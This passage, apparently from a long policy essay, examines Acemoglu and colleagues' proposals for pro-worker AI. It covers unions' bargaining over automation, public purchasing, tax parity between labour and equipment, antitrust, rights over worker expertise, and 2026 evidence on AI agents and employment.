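Other studies that Belloc and colleagues review point in different directions:

- Giorgio Presidente found that industries with more past strikes later adopted more robots, as the replacement argument predicts.
- Sabrina Genz and colleagues found that German works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants with a lot of physically demanding work.
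- Simon Jäger and colleagues found that seats for workers on company boards increased investment in physical capital and had no effect on wages.

Studies of unions and investment in general are just as mixed. *Do More Powerful Unions Generate Better Pro-Worker Outcomes?* (Palagashvili and Sharfuddin, 2025), a paper from the free-market Mercatus Center, concludes that American unions raised pay in the short run but often reduced investment, productivity and later employment. If that is right, hold-up may be as serious a problem as automation.

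Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021) come closest to a theory of steering inside the firm in *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance*. In their model, one stable arrangement combines employee representation with jobs that are hard to automate, and another has no representation. Giving workers a voice might therefore lead firms to design different jobs. The German and Italian results neither confirm this nor rule it out, because they measure what firms bought and include little about how firms redesigned the work.

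### What unions have won on AI

American law gives unions some say in decisions about AI but no veto. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer must bargain in good faith with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but it does not have to reach an agreement. Decades of case law have extended this duty to technology that changes working conditions. A union can more easily make an employer bargain over the effects of automation than over the decision to automate. In *First National Maintenance* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer had to bargain over the effects of closing part of its business but not over the decision to close. Employers can argue that replacing people with software is a similar decision.

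A strike can win more than the law requires. Hollywood's writers struck for almost five months in 2023 and won a contract that restricted AI-generated scripts, made studios disclose AI-generated material and let writers decide whether and how to use AI software. Virginia Doellgast, who studies labour relations at Cornell, and Nell Geiser, research director of the Communications Workers of America union, describe these terms in *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Studios could still buy AI, but they had less to gain from using it to replace writers and more to gain from tools that writers would choose.

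Other unions have won similar limits. The 2023 contract at the delivery company UPS barred the company until 2028 from introducing drones, driverless vehicles and other new technology that would eliminate significant parts of the workforce. Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas won back control over the order in which they clean rooms, using data from the software that assigned the rooms.

Most union members have much weaker protection, or do not know what they have. In the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez reports a survey of 1,634 union members from early 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated tracking, and 42% did not know. The most common clause, which 23% reported, requires employers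 to tell workers before introducing such tools. Others let workers see, correct or dispute the data. These clauses are useful against unfair discipline, but most do not restrict whether employers adopt the tools. The survey did not ask about job replacement.

Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause. Preparing to strike may help unions win clauses, or stronger unions may be more likely to do both. Clauses were more common in contracts from 2021 or earlier (51%) than in those from 2024 and 2025 (36%), so they did not simply become more common as AI spread.

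At Deutsche Telekom, stronger rights give workers influence over the technology they use. Managers must consult the works council before they buy new technology, and the two sides then decide whether to ban a tool or negotiate over it. Call-centre staff can choose whether to use an AI assistant that looks up information during calls. Most do, and they have helped to correct its mistakes. Doellgast and Geiser report that managers credited this approach with better customer service. This evidence comes from one company, without a comparison group.

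### Can bargaining reach the companies that develop AI?

A union contract with a studio or a telephone company does not bind the developer of the AI model that the employer uses. The most likely way for unions to influence developers is through the employers that buy AI. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers have a strong incentive to supply automation if buyers prefer it. By the same reasoning, if enough employers had to use AI in ways that kept skilled people in charge, tools for those people should sell better.

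Union membership in the United States is too low for this to have much effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 9.9% of employees as union members in 2024, and only 5.9% in the private sector. If 38% of private-sector members have a clause on monitoring, the clauses cover little more than 2% of private-sector employees. A developer can ignore a market that small, or sell the same general-purpose model to everyone and let each customer work out what its contracts allow.

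Bargaining is more likely to work where one union negotiates with most of an industry, as the writers' guild did. A studio that accepted limits on AI knew that its main rivals had accepted them too. Most American bargaining happens one workplace at a time, so employers can move work to a site without a union. Even the writers had little influence over AI developers. Their contract did not settle whether companies could train AI on their scripts, and the guild only reserved the right to object.

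## What do they propose for AI, and do the proposals stand up?

Acemoglu and Johnson's proposals for AI rely mostly on government, through what it buys, which research it funds, how it taxes employers and what legal rights it gives workers. Unions play only a small part. Public purchasing in health care and education looks like the most promising proposal, and taxing labour and capital equally has a clear rationale. But there is little evidence that AI companies neglect pro-worker tools, and better AI agents have made it less plausible that AI is more useful for helping workers than for replacing them.

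### From the book to the nine proposals

Marcus Shera, reviewing *Power and Progress* for the Independent Institute, summarizes its remedies as regulation, taxes, subsidies, antitrust action and public investment in research. Later in 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson wrote a policy memo with Autor, which MIT Sloan covered in *AI needs to be more ‘pro-worker.’ These 5 policies can help*. That November, Acemoglu proposed six ideas to a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony* (2023). The three economists proposed nine in a February 2026 paper. The table compares the memo, the testimony and the 2026 paper, using a commentary reprinted in the Dhaka Courier as the source for the memo.

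| Proposal | Memo (2023) | Senate testimony (2023) | Paper (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research money for AI that helps workers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with prizes |
| Equal taxes on labour and on equipment or software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steering AI in health care and education | Yes | As areas for research | Yes |
| AI expertise inside government | Yes | Perhaps a new research agency | Yes |
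| Limits on workplace surveillance | Yes | Yes | As an example under worker voice |
| Worker voice | Yes | No | Yes |
| Antitrust | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rights over data or expertise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on digital advertising | No | Yes | No |
| Looser occupational licensing | No | No | Yes |

### How much do the proposals depend on unions?

Countervailing power is central to the book, but Acemoglu's six ideas for the Senate do not include unions. He did tell the senators that legal unions had helped British workers after 1850. In the 2026 paper, worker voice is one of nine items and gets one paragraph. Acemoglu and colleagues write there that workers lack a meaningful say over AI and that new institutions for worker input "could prove valuable". Unions and other groups would explain what workers need and lobby for protective rules, such as safety limits on untested AI and intrusive monitoring.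 The paragraph proposes no change to bargaining law.

The Economic Policy Institute proposes a quite different, union-minded programme in *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*. In the first part, on collective bargaining, it asks Congress to pass the Protecting the Right to Organize Act and suggests clarifying workers' right to bargain about AI.

Acemoglu's own 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, explains some of the difference. In it he argues for a "working-class liberalism" that puts shared prosperity, jobs and public services first. He counts as working class anyone who lives mainly on earnings from the labour market. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that Scandinavian social democracy is the wrong model for today because it relied so heavily on unions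 and an industrial working class. He still favours unions because workers need representation and because unions teach people to take part in democracy, though he thinks teachers' unions no longer serve children. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026) quotes him calling union participation "a very important form of local governance".

Critics on the left think this is not enough. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu for raising workers' interests at all but calls his proposals "all too vague". A review of the new book, Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), asks for a fuller account of worker organisation. The charge of vagueness is unfair to the tax proposal, which includes numbers, but it fits the paragraph on worker voice. The lack of detail there also matters for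 the other eight proposals, because AI companies and many employers would oppose some of them and the paper does not explain who would make a government adopt them.

### Why would AI companies neglect pro-worker tools?

Acemoglu and colleagues give three reasons why developers may not build tools that make workers more productive, even though such tools should be profitable.

- **Customer demand.** Developers supply automation if employers prefer it, and rents give employers a reason to.
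- **Path dependence.** The leading companies already know how to sell automation to businesses. Start-ups tend to build what those companies will buy, and a pro-worker tool may need years of investment while automation software is ready now.
- **The pursuit of human-level AI.** OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers with that goal have little reason to work on machines that need a skilled person beside them, and an employer who expects AGI within a few years has little reason to buy such machines.

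Acemoglu and colleagues accept that the first problem might correct itself if pro-worker tools offer profits that nobody has taken. The other two could last longer.

They have little evidence that any of this is happening on a large scale. They say that no authoritative estimates exist and that they rely on anecdotes and an informal assessment. In his testimony Acemoglu cited a study of the late 2010s, in which workplaces with tasks that AI could do adopted it first and cut back their hiring, but the study predates the current kind of AI. One of their own examples points the other way, because the market supplied a pro-worker tool by itself. In 2024 developers at a Chinese delivery platform noticed that couriers with hearing impairments got worse reviews, because couriers have to phone customers to get into buildings. The developers added a chatbot that converts between text and speech, and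 the gap in reviews closed.

Joshua Gans, an economist who has co-written two books on AI, disputed the diagnosis in *Power and Progress* when the book came out. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, he objected to two of its assumptions: that AI would bring only small productivity gains, and that employers would take a short-term view of what workers contribute. He argued that firms adopt AI only where the gains are large, because adopting it means reorganising the business. He pointed to programmers whose productivity had risen by as much as 50% with an AI assistant, and noted that hospitals had kept hiring radiologists after AI experts said it was time to stop training them.

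The 2026 paper answers the second objection better than the book did, because rent dissipation can be profitable even for an employer who takes a long view. Recent evidence on AI agents has strengthened Gans's first objection.

### Public purchasing and research money

The government has the most influence as a customer. Americans spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of it. Public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues want federal and state governments to set goals for how AI should support nurses and teachers, then buy tools that meet those goals. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, could also pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with the help of AI. Clinics would then earn money from tools that need a nurse, which would give developers a reason to make such tools.

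Governments have changed technology in these sectors before. After a 2009 law introduced incentives and penalties for hospitals, the share with electronic health records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Subsidies that began in 1996 helped bring the internet to schools. These programmes show that public money can spread a technology quickly, but neither was designed to make workers' skills more valuable. The US patent office is a closer example. It introduced an AI tool that finds earlier inventions similar to the one under review, and by June 2024 almost 80% of examiners had used AI search. Acemoglu and colleagues call the tool pro-worker only tentatively. The time saved might let examiners make harder comparisons, or the office might need fewer examiners.

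Their hesitation illustrates a problem that Gans raised in 2026. He argued that the two requirements in the definition of pro-worker AI can conflict. A tool must expand workers' abilities and make expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. Universal schooling made reading less scarce, and nobody calls it anti-worker. Acemoglu and colleagues allow that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society, which answers the point about schooling. But they don't explain how a purchasing official is supposed to predict whether a teaching tool will create new skills or let less trained people replace teachers.

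The proposal to loosen licensing makes this harder. If nurse practitioners can do more with AI, rules that reserve work for doctors waste more of their ability. The American Medical Association has resisted changing such rules for decades. Looser rules would probably help nurses and patients, but they would also encourage expertise-levelling tools, which have mixed effects on workers, and weaken one of the country's best organised professions.

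*The Economist* made almost the opposite complaint from Gans's in an article published on 17 August 2026, "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Most of the dispute concerned Acemoglu's research on institutions, but according to Ozturk, in *The Economist versus Acemoglu*, the magazine also treated pro-worker AI as an attractive idea that was too obvious to be interesting. The aim may be obvious, but there is no obvious way to tell reliably whether a tool is pro-worker.

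Acemoglu replied that the article "feels like a hit piece", as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. Four days after the article appeared, he restated his policies in *Nature*. The commentary in the Dhaka Courier suggests that the magazine was protecting the AI industry, and points out that the head of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on the board of Meta. The magazine's motives have no bearing on whether the proposals would work. Noah Smith, whom the magazine quoted as a critic, took the more sensible view that most of its criticisms were fair but did not discredit Acemoglu.

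Research grants give the government much less influence over AI than purchasing does. The federal government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, about a seven-hundredth of what public insurance spends on health care. Industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Grants could still pay for work that companies neglect, such as research on how to design AI that improves a person's judgment. Many existing combinations of a person and an AI do worse than the person or the AI alone. For products, Acemoglu and colleagues prefer prizes, so that developers compete and the government does not have to specify the winning design in advance.

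Shera doubts that even well-meaning officials could steer research. "Technology is not researched from a menu," he writes. Computers helped clerks and scientists for decades and then made possible the AI that may replace them, so an official who backed computers to help workers would also have helped bring about that AI. He also expects the companies best at lobbying to persuade officials that their products are the pro-worker ones. Like Smith, he finds no government policy in the book that steered technology in workers' favour.

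Acemoglu told Cowen that he does not want a regulator to decide which AI is pro-worker. He said change has to begin with the aspirations of technology companies, with public policy playing a supporting role. This rules out the most intrusive version of what Shera fears. Prizes also reduce the need for foresight, but officials must still write the rules and judge the entries, and lobbyists can influence both. Acemoglu and colleagues are also unsure whether American politics could tolerate many failures among publicly funded firms.

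### Taxes, competition and rights over expertise

Taxing labour and equipment equally requires less of officials, because they don't have to judge individual tools. In a 2020 publication, Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that firms and workers together pay tax of 25–30% on labour, while firms and investors pay about 5% on equipment and computers. Acemoglu cited this estimate in his testimony.

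Suppose a worker costs 100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs 115. If tax adds 25% to the cost of the worker and 5% to that of the machine, the firm compares 125 with 120.75 and buys the machine. It saves 4.25, although the machine uses 15 more in resources. With a tax of 15% on both, the firm compares 115 with 132.25 and keeps the worker. The firm would still buy a machine that cost 90, so the reform discourages only automation that is profitable because of the difference in tax rates.

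Gans complains that the nine proposals have no obvious connection to a market failure. That is a fair criticism of some of them, such as building AI expertise in government, but the tax proposal corrects a specific distortion. Its weakness is that a higher tax on software would hit a mechanic's AI assistant as well as a program that replaces the mechanic. Cutting payroll taxes, one of the options in Acemoglu's testimony, avoids this problem because it lowers the cost of employing a mechanic who uses the assistant. However, the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

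Some evidence suggests that inventors respond to the cost of labour. In a 2026 paper that Smith reviews, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found more labour-saving patents in countries and regions with lower birth rates, and faster wage growth in American regions with lower birth rates. Smith replies that the results on growth across countries lose statistical significance after the researchers control for education, urbanisation and other differences. He also thinks the paper contradicts Acemoglu's warnings about AI, because here labour-saving technology raises pay. Acemoglu told Cowen that automation can be valuable when workers are scarce. That is consistent with his theory, but it means that an ageing country might not want to discourage automation as much as the proposals imply.

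The case for antitrust follows from path dependence. If a few large companies decide what start-ups build, then blocking mergers and predatory pricing could make room for other business models. Cowen objected that businesses can already choose cheap open-source models. Acemoglu said there was perhaps a 30% chance that profits and power will end up with someone other than the makers of the largest models, but that he was making the number up. A more basic problem is that competition gives customers what they want, so if employers want automation, more competitors will supply more of it.

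The last main proposal, from Acemoglu and colleagues, is for laws that give workers some ownership of their expertise. Companies can train AI on recordings of their best employees and then dispense with those employees, which they compare to being made to train an apprentice who will take your job. In his 2023 version of the proposal, Acemoglu argued that property rights over data would also encourage companies to pay for better data. But an employer could require new staff to sign the right away. Workers with few other options would probably sign, so the right would be worth much more if a union negotiated its price.

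### Does AI collaborate better than it automates?

Acemoglu and colleagues believe that AI will usually be better at collaborating with people than at automating their work. They argue that an automated system has to be almost flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes, whereas a doctor can benefit from an imperfect stethoscope. They also say AGI is distant. Evidence from late 2026 makes their claim about collaboration less convincing for work that a customer can easily check.

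The best test gives AI whole jobs to do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent's work matched that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

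An agent that fails more than half the time is far from flawless, but it can still replace a good deal of labour. Suppose a freelancer charges $1,000. A customer could let the agent try first and hire the freelancer only if the result is poor. If the agent succeeds with probability p, this saves money whenever

cost of the attempt + cost of checking it < p × $1,000

The attempt and the check together would have to cost less than $25 at 2.5%, but could cost up to $413 at 41.3%. The calculation assumes that the customer can recognise bad work and that a failure does no other harm. Neither assumption holds for surgery, and teachers' mistakes may take years to show. The paper's reasoning is therefore strongest in health care and education, where its authors want to start.

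AI ability is also uneven within a single company. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve its models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. Acemoglu and colleagues had cited earlier work by two of them to support the case for collaboration.

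The distance to AGI is harder to judge. In 2023 Acemoglu told the Senate that he did not think AGI was feasible within several decades, while the 2026 paper calls it distant but accepts that it could come sooner. The paper argues for preparing for several futures, since people can use the prospect of AGI to dismiss almost any other investment. This is a good reason to develop pro-worker tools under uncertainty, but it offers workers little if AGI does arrive soon, when redistribution would matter more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that the new book also calls for a stronger safety net and more redistribution.

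So far the economy has changed much less than the models have. In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) by less than 0.53% over ten years. In July 2026 Cowen suggested to him that half a percentage point a year was plausible, or about 5% over a decade. Acemoglu said he would now raise his forecast "a little bit, but not radically", because models had improved faster than he expected but useful applications had spread slowly. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, but this doesn't test Acemoglu's forecast, which was about the use of AI.

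The job figures are ambiguous too. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, but hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). The count leaves out people who were never hired, and it may include cuts companies would have made anyway. Goldman also thinks AI is holding down customer service employment, but Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August that it had barely changed.
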